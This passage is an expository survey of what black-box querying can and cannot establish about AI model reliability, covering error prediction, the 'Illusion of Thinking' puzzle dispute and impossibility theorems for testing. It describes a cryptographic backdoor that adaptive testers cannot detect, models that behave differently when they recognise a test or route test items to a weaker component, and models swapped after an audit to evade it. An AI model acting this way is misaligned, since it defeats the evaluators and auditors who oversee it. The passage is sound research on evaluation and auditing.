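A confirmation sample gives one failure rate for all inputs, but users often want to know whether the model will get a particular input right. A tester who predicts this from a fitted boundary assumes that a single scale of difficulty orders the inputs, so that the pass probability never rises as difficulty increases. The tester also assumes that the pass probability is very close to 1 well below the boundary.

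Isolated failures among easy inputs break the second assumption, and a fitted curve can miss them entirely. The hand-fitted addition curve predicts that the model fails on 0.4 per cent of two-digit sums. If the model also misreads one in 50 of those sums as a date, it fails on about 2.4 per cent of them, six times the predicted rate. The tester would not see these failures, because the shortest sums tested had four digits.

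Success on harder inputs breaks the first assumption. This is less dangerous in itself, but it means the difficulty scale leaves out something that affects performance. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 4.5 per cent of low-difficulty problems in Swahili and 35.7 per cent of medium-difficulty ones. It mostly reasoned in Swahili on the easier problems but almost never did on the harder ones, so it may have done better because it reasoned better in another language.

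There is also good evidence that inputs can be ordered by difficulty, at least on average. *RELIC* (2025) tests whether models can tell if a string of words obeys a grammar given in the prompt. Accuracy fell nearly to chance as the grammars and strings got longer, and the same grammars and strings were hard for most models. The main exceptions were two small versions of GPT-4.1, which tended to answer "yes" regardless of the string.

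### Errors on easy items

The best-known evidence against a region of inputs where a model is dependable is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, the researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner summarised the study's argument that larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simple ones, and tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of declining to answer. No level of difficulty was free of errors. Schellaert adds, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that human supervision does not solve the problem, because people trust the models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers.

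The researchers later listed dozens of similar failures in models they could not include in the study, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and a list of failures cannot show how often the models fail.

Some apparent errors on easy items are errors in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous questions from simple benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. The average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 on one benchmark, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on another. After this cleaning, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

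Newer models make fewer such errors, but small changes in wording still expose them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with the share of requests that a model handles correctly in all ten slightly different versions. On requests that specify a word count, GPT-5 scored 96 per cent on the first measure and 88 per cent on the second. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83 and 40 per cent.

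These figures also show that failures cluster on particular requests. If GPT-5 had an independent 96 per cent chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten versions of a request only 66 per cent of the time. It did so 88 per cent of the time, so most requests must have a pass rate above 96 per cent and a minority a rate well below it. A tester who tries only one wording of each request cannot tell which requests belong to that minority.

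An irrelevant detail can have a larger effect. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam with and without a red herring added to the problems. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 21.4 points on problems that a model solved at least half the time without the red herring, where it had more accuracy to lose. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself rated as easy. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to whether they solved them.

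Human ratings of difficulty are an unreliable guide to which inputs a model will fail on. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. People easily found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed some of these words more than 92 per cent of the time. Puzzle difficulty correlated more strongly between models than between any model and people, although the average correlation between models was only 0.46. This supports using other models' results to measure difficulty, as the Rasch approach does, but the correlation is too weak for one scale to predict individual results well.

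### Rating tasks by the demands they make

Using several scales can improve the predictions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each item on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about a character's false belief might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

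A language model assigns the levels, from 0 to "5 or above", by following a written rubric for each scale. Unlike Rasch difficulties, the ratings therefore do not depend on which models took the test. The full set, ADeLe, contains 289,944 ratings of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on these items. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only the items at each level whose demands on the other scales were no higher than that level. They fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level and defined its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This ability is a failure boundary, so a user who wants dependable answers has to stay well below it.

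The curves are steep on some scales, such as attention, where the boundary predicts success well on either side, but much flatter on others, such as knowledge of social science.

Zhou and colleagues predict individual results with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compare it with a random forest that uses a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

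| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, a predictor trained on the ratings does no better than the fine-tuned model, although it trains in seconds instead of 300 hours. It does better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, where a predictor that relies on wording can fail badly.

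Predictions for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, worsened the most. Their AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the set has too few very hard items to show where strong models fail. This is a concern for using the method on current models, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges in a 2026 note that much more powerful models have appeared since it developed this version.

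Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88 per cent accurate on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The matching figures in the 2025 paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for new items from familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88 per cent of the predictions are right.

The predictor also does not guarantee a region without errors. o1 failed on about 16 per cent of all items. If the predictor has an AUROC of 0.71 and its scores for successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, the failure rate would be about 8 per cent on the half of the items it rates safest and about 4 per cent on the safest tenth. A developer could use these predictions to send risky requests to a person or a better model, but would still need a confirmation sample from the remaining requests to bound their failure rate.

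The predicted probabilities were accurate on average. Zhou and colleagues grouped items with similar predictions and compared the predictions with the observed success rates in each group. The average gap was 1.1 percentage points on familiar tasks, 2.2 on new tasks and 3.7 on new benchmarks. Gaps of this size matter little when choosing between models, but they are too large to support a claim that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

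### Predicting errors from follow-up questions

Demand ratings use only the question, so they can predict a failure before the model answers. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box LLMs through Self-Queries*, wait for the answer and then ask the model about it. Their method, QueRE, uses about 50 follow-up prompts, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" GPT-4 wrote most of them. For each prompt, they record the probability that the model assigns to "yes".

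A linear classifier takes the probabilities of the model's replies as inputs and learns from labelled examples how they relate to correct and incorrect answers. It also uses the model's stated confidence before and after answering, and the probabilities of the model's possible answers. If an API returns only text, a tester can estimate the probabilities by asking each question several times. In a test on GPT-3.5, using these estimates lowered the AUROC by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

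Sam and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on seven sets of questions. They compared QueRE with simpler signals, such as the model's confidence or answer probabilities alone, and with two methods that use more access to the model, one of which reads its hidden state (the numbers it computes internally). QueRE beat every alternative on the two sets with open-ended answers and was usually the best black-box method on the other five.

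To see whether the classifier works on other data, they trained it on one open-ended dataset and tested it on the other, using Llama 3 70B. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training set | Test set | QueRE | Answer probabilities | Confidence after answering | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.490 |
| Natural Questions | SQuAD | 0.793 | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.497 |

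The hidden-state classifier did no better than guessing on the new set. QueRE generalised much better, though in the second row it did only slightly better than asking a single question about confidence. When Sam and colleagues transferred classifiers between different sizes of Llama 3, the AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.83. Both sets contain short-answer factual questions, so these results are little evidence of whether the classifier would work on code, for example.

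Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated passages of text. This often made the classifier's predictions worse but sometimes improved them. The classifier seems to pick up statistical traces of an error whatever the follow-up text is about, so the questions may not work by getting the model to reflect on its answer.

Sam and colleagues also calculate generalisation bounds for the classifier's accuracy, not for the model's failure rate. With 99 per cent confidence, the classifier correctly judges at least 81 per cent of Llama 3 8B's answers on SQuAD. For the 70B model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the lower bound is only 52 per cent. If the model were right 60 per cent of the time, a classifier that called every answer correct would exceed that bound. The bounds also assume that the model did not see the test questions in training.

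### A disputed boundary: *The Illusion of Thinking*

A tester can measure a boundary carefully and still be wrong about what causes it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. A program checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each size.

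In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two rows of checkers. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

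For every model, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. The table gives typical collapse points for three of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

A puzzle that takes more moves is clearly not always harder for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training. Even within the Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10.

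Two other results led the researchers to suspect a basic limit on reasoning. Near the collapse point, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt barely changed where they collapsed.

### Impossible puzzles and very long answers

The most damaging objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three. The original study included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure, so those results reflected a limit of the test. Running an ordinary puzzle-solving program on every case beforehand would have revealed the mistake.

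Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revised version. They replied that their main finding still held because the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A tester who added pairs while keeping the boat at three would have seen accuracy fall and then hit the impossible cases, and might have concluded that the model could not handle larger groups.

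Lawsen's second objection was that the answers might be too long for the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, so the revised study leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models' accuracy collapsed well before that point, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early without reaching the limit, citing one output that included a note about cutting the list short.

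The position of the first mistake helps to separate these explanations, because a model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list, while one that loses track makes a wrong move. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023, far short of any length limit. Early stopping therefore does not explain those failures, though it may explain others.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks, across ten attempts at each size. They also had two copies of the model take turns, which lowered the boundary to four disks. At that size the pair began to struggle, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

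Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Most attempts succeeded, but there were too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for this puzzle are widely available and were probably in the training data, so writing one may not require any reasoning about the puzzle. The two tests also measure different abilities, since a model that can write the program may be unable to carry out hundreds of moves itself. Which ability matters depends on what users will ask the model to do.

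### Bad reasoning or accumulated slips?

A small chance of error on each move could also produce a collapse, even if the model's ability to choose the next move stayed the same throughout. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will complete 31 moves in a row 73 per cent of the time, but 255 moves only 8 per cent of the time.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking for only the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled randomly so that models could not rely on a memorised answer. Accuracy collapsed as the required number of moves grew, and the results fitted a formula for the build-up of small random errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar pattern on a task where the models already had the plan and the knowledge they needed. Nearly all got the first step right but made more errors as the task went on,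 though larger models lasted for more steps.

A fixed error rate per move explains only part of the Apple results. Claude's error rate must have risen with the number of disks, perhaps because there was more to keep track of. If a constant 1 per cent error rate had caused its mistakes around move 100, Claude would also have failed about a quarter of the five-disk puzzles, which it nearly always solved.

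Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so random token choice did not cause the collapse, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness. On Blocks World, the same change moved the collapse from 30 blocks down to 4, so reporting only one setting would have given a very misleading boundary.

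Separating the parts of the task is a better way to locate the problem. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, which distinguishes a wrong move from a right move followed by a wrong position. In another version, the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. If it succeeds on nearly all single moves but fails on the full sequence, the likely cause is accumulated errors or a confusing history rather than ignorance of the rules.

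### Newer models

The 2025 collapse points come from models that are now well out of date. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds on Blocks World problems and still performs well when the researchers disguise them. The amount of reasoning it writes grows in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas Shojaee and colleagues saw reasoning decline near the collapse point. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to models as recent as GPT-5 Pro, and still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to track.

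Nobody seems to have published results on the original four puzzles for the leading models of late 2026. If somebody does, the number of disks will be a poor measure of progress, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that can reliably write ten times as many moves will gain only about three disks. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, no model can list the moves for more than 13 disks, however well it reasons. To find the boundary of a stronger model, a tester would need a puzzle that becomes harder without requiring such long answers.

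## What can no amount of querying establish?

A confirmation sample can show that a model rarely fails, but some claims require that it never fail, such as the claim that it correctly adds every pair of numbers below a million or that it never breaks a formatting rule. To support such a claim by querying alone, a tester must either try every input or assume something about how the untested inputs relate to the tested ones.

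### A hidden block of failures

Wu and colleagues prove that this problem remains even if the tester knows that the model is small. Each input is a string of $n$ bits, so there are $2^n$ inputs, numbered from 0. For example, 40 bits can encode any pair of numbers up to about a million, which gives about 1.1 trillion inputs. The tester may choose each query based on earlier results, and must estimate how many inputs the model fails on, with an error of at most $M$.

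The proof uses a perfect model and a flawed one that fails on a single block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs. If $M$ is 1,000, the block has 2,001 inputs. The flawed model might get every sum right except when adding 483,112 to a number from 270,000 to 272,000.

1. Toss a coin to decide which model the tester gets. If it is the flawed one, put the block in a random place.
2. Suppose the tester follows a fixed rule for choosing queries. As long as every answer is right, the rule always produces the same list of $T$ queries, so adapting to the results gives no advantage.
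3. Each query lands in the block with a chance of about $(2M+1)/2^n$. The chance that any of the $T$ queries does so is therefore at most about $T(2M+1)/2^n$.
4. If that is no more than a quarter, the flawed model passes every test at least three-quarters of the time. The tester then sees exactly what a perfect model would have produced, and has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of $M$ or less is too low for the flawed model by more than $M$, and a higher estimate is too high for the perfect one by more than $M$.
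5. The tester therefore goes wrong at least $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34=\tfrac38$ of the time. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed rules.

So no tester can succeed two-thirds of the time on every small model if

$$T(2M+1)\le 2^{n-2}.$$

For 40-bit inputs and 2,001 failures, this result applies to any tester who makes up to about 137 million queries. A tester with enough money could exceed that, but for pairs of numbers up to about a billion, which take 60 bits, the limit rises to 144 trillion queries.

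Limiting the model's size does not rule out the flaw, because the flawed model only has to check whether an input lies between two fixed numbers. Knowing the flaw's shape would help a little. A tester who knew that the failures formed one block of 2,001 could be sure of hitting it by querying every 2,001st input, but this would still take about 549 million queries. It would not work if the failures were scattered.

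The tester can still estimate an average failure rate. If all 40-bit inputs are equally common, the flawed model fails on about 1.8 in a billion. After 137 million random draws without a failure, the tester could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 22 in a billion, and that claim would be true of both models. If users often ask for sums in the block, draws from the operating distribution will land there just as often. The χ²-radius theorem is unaffected for the same reason.

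### One extra gate

Expert help in choosing the inputs might let the tester do better. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study the most favourable case, in which someone who knows all the right answers picks the tests. They look for the smallest set of examples that only a correct model could pass, given a limit on what the model can compute.

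The first example is threshold circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Each gate adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Under a given limit on the number of gates, some functions can be checked with a small set of test inputs, whose size grows only as a power of $n$. If the limit rises by a single gate, the tester has to check all $2^n$ inputs, because the extra gate can detect one particular input and reverse the answer there. There are $2^n$ such flawed circuits, one for each input, and each test rules out only one of them.

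The same holds for an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with one extra attention head (a component that combines information from different parts of the input) and six extra numbers in its internal representation of each position. The number of tests still grows exponentially if the tester accepts a number of mistakes that grows only as a power of $n$. Guaranteeing that the model is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs takes fewer tests, but with 40-bit inputs this allows up to 11 billion mistakes.

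These are worst cases, but rare errors can arise without anyone planting them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with detailed supervision of the intermediate steps, and kept models that had passed extensive checks without an error. Some of these models still made mistakes on a large new test set, often on different inputs from one another. However, a large random sample did find these errors, so they were much more common than the failures in the theorem could be, and training may still be unlikely to produce a flaw that well hidden.

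### A condition that is rare in testing and common in use

Rare failures matter most when the inputs that cause them are rare in the tests but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow, and a customer who lives where it snows all winter. Similarly, a language model's tests may contain little abusive language, while some of its users write almost entirely abusive messages.

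Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that meet the condition, $\delta$ the share of real inputs that do, and $L$ the difference between the model's failure rates with and without it. Srivastava compares this model with one that the condition does not affect. For at least one of the two, a tester who draws $m$ random test inputs will misjudge the failure rate in use by an average of at least

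$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose the car always fails in snow and never otherwise, and that snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on half of the customer's trips. A set of 1,000 random tests has a 90 per cent chance of including no snow. The results then look the same as those of a car that handles snow perfectly, although the two cars' failure rates on the customer's trips differ by 50 percentage points. The formula gives an average error of at least 11 points.

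It takes about 30,000 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of including snow at least once. The tester would then also need to know how often customers drive in snow. If the tests come from the operating distribution, $\varepsilon$ equals $\delta$, and the formula gives at most about $0.09/m$, which is less than one in 10,000 for 1,000 tests. Srivastava's result is therefore a limit on testing with the wrong mix of inputs. It complements the earlier bounds, which cover a limited shift between generated and real inputs.

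A tester who can choose the inputs does not have to wait for snow. To study such testers, Srivastava scatters the condition over the inputs at random, so that every new query has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of meeting it, whatever the earlier results were. In the current version of the paper, dated 20 February 2026, the lower limit on the average error for these adaptive testers is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

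This limit is much lower because it contains $\varepsilon$ where the first formula has $\delta$. A condition scattered at random is, on average, as rare in use as in testing. With 1,000 queries, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, the guaranteed error is only about 0.002 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester would miss a large risk.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large risk that adaptive testers cannot find. Each input has two parts, and the model fails when a secret function of the second part equals the first. Someone who holds the key can make every real input trigger the failure, while a tester without it has almost no chance of constructing an input that does. The argument relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester having no way to compute the secret function. The construction is a deliberate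 backdoor, so it is more relevant to security than to ordinary mistakes.

More generally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems construct worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. If people can name a condition, such as snow, they can test the model under it and weight the results by how often it occurs in use, but conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to address.

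### A model that changes after the audit

So far, we have assumed that the model doesn't change during testing. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a company that shows an auditor a fair model and later replaces it. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, because the auditor could repeat them, but it can answer any other query differently.

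Demographic parity compares how often a model gives a favourable decision to two groups. If a lender's model approves 70 per cent of applicants in one group and 50 per cent in the other, the gap is 0.2. The gap can run from −1 to 1, so replacing the model could change it by as much as 2.

If the company's models could fit any set of answers, the largest possible change after the audit is

$$2-(\text{share of group A tested}+\text{share of group B tested}).$$

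Suppose there are 1,000 possible applicants, 300 in group A and 700 in group B, and the auditor tests a tenth of each group. The gap between the groups' approval rates could still change by 1.8, because the company could approve all the untested applicants in group A and refuse all those in group B, or do the reverse. It makes no difference which 30 and which 70 people the auditor chose, because one person's result can't be used to predict another's. No strategy can therefore do better than picking people at random in the same proportions.

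The result depends on the models' capacity, which Godinot and colleagues measure by how well a type of model can fit random labels (its Rademacher complexity). They also analyse a toy model that memorises a limited number of answers and returns "no" for every other input. With 1,000 inputs and 100 queries, the best possible audit beats a random one when the model can memorise few answers, but this advantage disappears once the model can memorise more than 70 per cent of the inputs.

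Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any test set and still predict well elsewhere. But their formula for this case gives a lower limit of zero or less when the auditor samples both groups at the same rate, so it does not establish the claim for such audits. Their experiments are better evidence about realistic models. They tried 500 settings of four kinds of model, from linear classifiers to collections of decision trees, on three datasets about students, criminal defendants and incomes, with the auditor testing a tenth of each dataset. Models with more capacity generally left more room for manipulation, and on two of the datasets the possible change came close to the maximum of 2.

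On the two larger datasets, the most accurate settings left little room for manipulation, so a company that just wants an accurate model will often be easy to audit. But a company that wanted to evade the audit could usually switch to the most manipulable setting while losing less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates, which are proofs that the company produces and the auditor can easily check.

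A random sample still estimates the gap for the model that the company showed, but one round of queries cannot give the auditor a guarantee about a model that the company has yet to deploy. A replacement needs a fresh audit, like any new version.

### Test items that the model may have seen

A model can also appear better than it is if it was trained on the test items. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks when a tester can still trust the results if every test item might have leaked. The tester draws items from the operating distribution, sees only the model's answers, and knows nothing about how the developer trained the model.

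A model that has memorised the test is good enough only if a fairly small number of inputs account for nearly all use. It might fail on everything else, but this matters little when other inputs are rare. Talwar's example is a chatbot in a transport app. Many users will ask how much a monthly pass costs, so the chatbot should get that question right, and it doesn't matter if it memorised the answer.

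Word use is concentrated in a fairly small vocabulary. In a collection of Reddit posts containing 4.2 billion words, Talwar notes, the 10,000 most common words make up nearly 93 per cent of the text, and the top 100,000 nearly 99 per cent. A tester could so check a program that reads single words aloud by trying a moderate number of them. Whole prompts are much more varied. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30 per cent of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. But two prompts for the same task can have different answers, so memorising one answer may not help with the other.

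For distributions without this concentration, the tester needs new inputs. Talwar shows that new inputs can be useful even when the tester doesn't know the correct answers, if the correct answers to different inputs are related in a known way. The method comes from program testing, and parity functions are a simple example.

### Where structure makes testing easy

Wu and colleagues use parity functions to show that their impossibility result does not apply to every kind of model. A parity function returns 1 if a fixed set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Two different parity functions differ on exactly half of all inputs, because at least one bit affects only one of them. Flipping that bit changes one function's output and not the other's, so each input where they agree pairs up with one where they differ.

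Suppose the tester knows that the model computes some parity function of 40-bit inputs, but not whether it is the right one. A wrong parity function has a one-half chance of failing each random test, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 of them. The tester can also identify the function exactly, and so verify the model on all 1.1 trillion inputs, with 40 chosen queries. Each query sets a single bit to 1, and the output shows whether the function depends on that bit.

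All of this assumes that the model computes a parity function, which queries can partly check. Take any two inputs and construct a third that has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. A parity function must output 0 on the third input if its outputs on the first two match, and 1 if they don't. The linearity test, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised for checking programs, checks this rule on random pairs. If a model breaks the rule on a share $\eta$ of pairs, it agrees with some parity function on at least $1-\eta$ of all inputs. If 299 random pairs all satisfy the rule, which takes 897 queries to check, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that $\eta$ is below 1 per cent.

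That still allows up to 11 billion exceptions, but a user can work around them. To find the answer for an input $x$, the user picks a random input $r$, asks the model about $r$ and about the combination of $x$ and $r$, and compares the two answers. Each query on its own is a uniformly random input, so each has at most a 1 per cent chance of hitting an exception, and the comparison gives the right answer at least 98 per cent of the time. Repeating this with several values of $r$ and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the model is wrong about $x$ itself. Talwar uses this procedure, called a self-corrector, to evaluate models whose test items may have leaked. Few of the tasks people give language models have a rule that relates the answers to different inputs in this way.

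### The Active Fourier Auditor

A model need not compute a parity function for parity functions to be useful. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, break a classifier down into many of them. Code each yes-or-no feature of the input as −1 or 1, and the model's answer in the same way. If all inputs are equally likely, the model can then be written as

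$$h(x)=\sum_S \hat h(S)\,\psi_S(x),\qquad \sum_S\hat h(S)^2=1,$$

where $\psi_S$ is the parity function that looks at the features in the set $S$, and the Fourier coefficient $\hat h(S)$ measures how closely the model follows it.

The auditor estimates robustness, which concerns how often the answer changes when some features flip at random. If each feature flips with probability $(1-\rho)/2$, the chance that the answer changes is

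$$\frac12\Bigl(1-\sum_S\rho^{|S|}\,\hat h(S)^2\Bigr),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. Ajarra and colleagues give the sum itself as the chance of a change, which can't be right: a model that always gives the same answer has a sum of 1 but never changes its answer. The sum measures agreement, and the formula above converts it.

With 40 features there are about 1.1 trillion coefficients, but often only the large ones matter. To find them, the auditor divides the parity functions into those that depend on the first feature and those that don't. It uses queries to estimate the total squared weight in each group, discards any group below a threshold, and splits the rest by the second feature. It repeats this for each remaining feature. Since the squared weights sum to 1, a threshold of 0.05 leaves at most 20 groups after each split. Ignoring sampling error, the auditor therefore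 has to estimate at most 1,600 group weights.

For robustness and individual fairness (whether similar people get similar decisions), Ajarra and colleagues calculate that the number of queries needed grows roughly as one over the permitted error, compared with one over the error squared for random sampling. Halving the error would then double the number of queries instead of quadrupling it. For group fairness, the gap between groups that Godinot and colleagues also study, the number still grows as one over the error squared.

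In the experiments, the auditor had a lower error than uniform sampling for group fairness in all nine combinations of dataset and model. The gain ranged from large (0.006 against 0.077 for a logistic regression on the criminal-defendant data) to small (0.120 against 0.127 for a random forest on data about drug use). The robustness comparison is harder to interpret. With 1,000 samples, uniform sampling had errors of up to 0.333, against 0.078 for the auditor. But a share estimated from 1,000 independent results has a standard error of at most 0.016, so random variation can't explain most of that error. One possible cause is that the uniform samples came from a different distribution from the data used to calculate the true value.

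This method's main assumption is unusually easy to check. If the squares of the coefficients the auditor has found add up to 0.95, the squares of the rest add up to only 0.05, and leaving them out changes the estimated chance of a different answer by at most 2.5 percentage points. The auditor would not notice a hidden block of 2,001 failures among 1.1 trillion inputs, because the block would change each coefficient by less than four billionths. It would change the average just as little, so the estimate would still be accurate.

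### Can queries check the assumptions?

Inferring a model's abilities from its test results always requires some assumption, as two imaginary models show. The first is a look-up table that contains only the right answers to the test items, so it gets a perfect score but has no ability beyond the test. The second recognises the test items and routes them to a weaker component, so it appears to lack an ability that it shows on all other inputs. Any set of results, good or bad, could have come from a model like one of these.

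Nobody thinks that current models work like this, perhaps because earlier models generalised to new inputs. But that evidence also comes from tests, and using it means assuming that the next model will resemble the earlier ones. This assumption is often reasonable, but two people who disagree about it can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

A random confirmation sample works against both hypothetical models without assuming anything about how they work, though the tester must assume that the sample matches real use. A look-up table built before the sample is drawn can contain answers only to inputs common enough to predict, and it will also get those right in use. The second model cannot distinguish the sample from ordinary requests if nothing about the requests or how they arrive reveals the test.

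The assumptions differ in how far queries can test them.

| Assumption | What queries can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes a parity function | It agrees with one on nearly all inputs | Exceptions among the rest |
| A few Fourier coefficients carry most of the weight | How much weight they carry | Failures too rare to affect the average |
| Nearby inputs behave alike | Whether this holds around the tested inputs | A small block of failures between them |
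| Harder inputs are never more likely to pass | Whether this holds on average for the tested items | Isolated failures on easy inputs |
| The model is below a certain size | Sometimes that it must be larger | Whether it really is that small |
| Test inputs resemble real ones | Nothing, without a sample of real inputs | How the two differ |

Queries can check the first two well because each describes an average over random inputs. The third and fourth are harder because testers usually rely on them for particular inputs they have not tried. A surrogate for the runway detector, for instance, can predict every result in a new random sample correctly and still be wrong about one unusual combination of angle and distance.

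Querying cannot establish the model's size or whether the test inputs resemble real ones. The provider would have to disclose or prove the size, and even then, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's result means that a size limit off by one gate could make the guarantee worthless. To compare the test inputs with real ones, the tester needs records of what users send.
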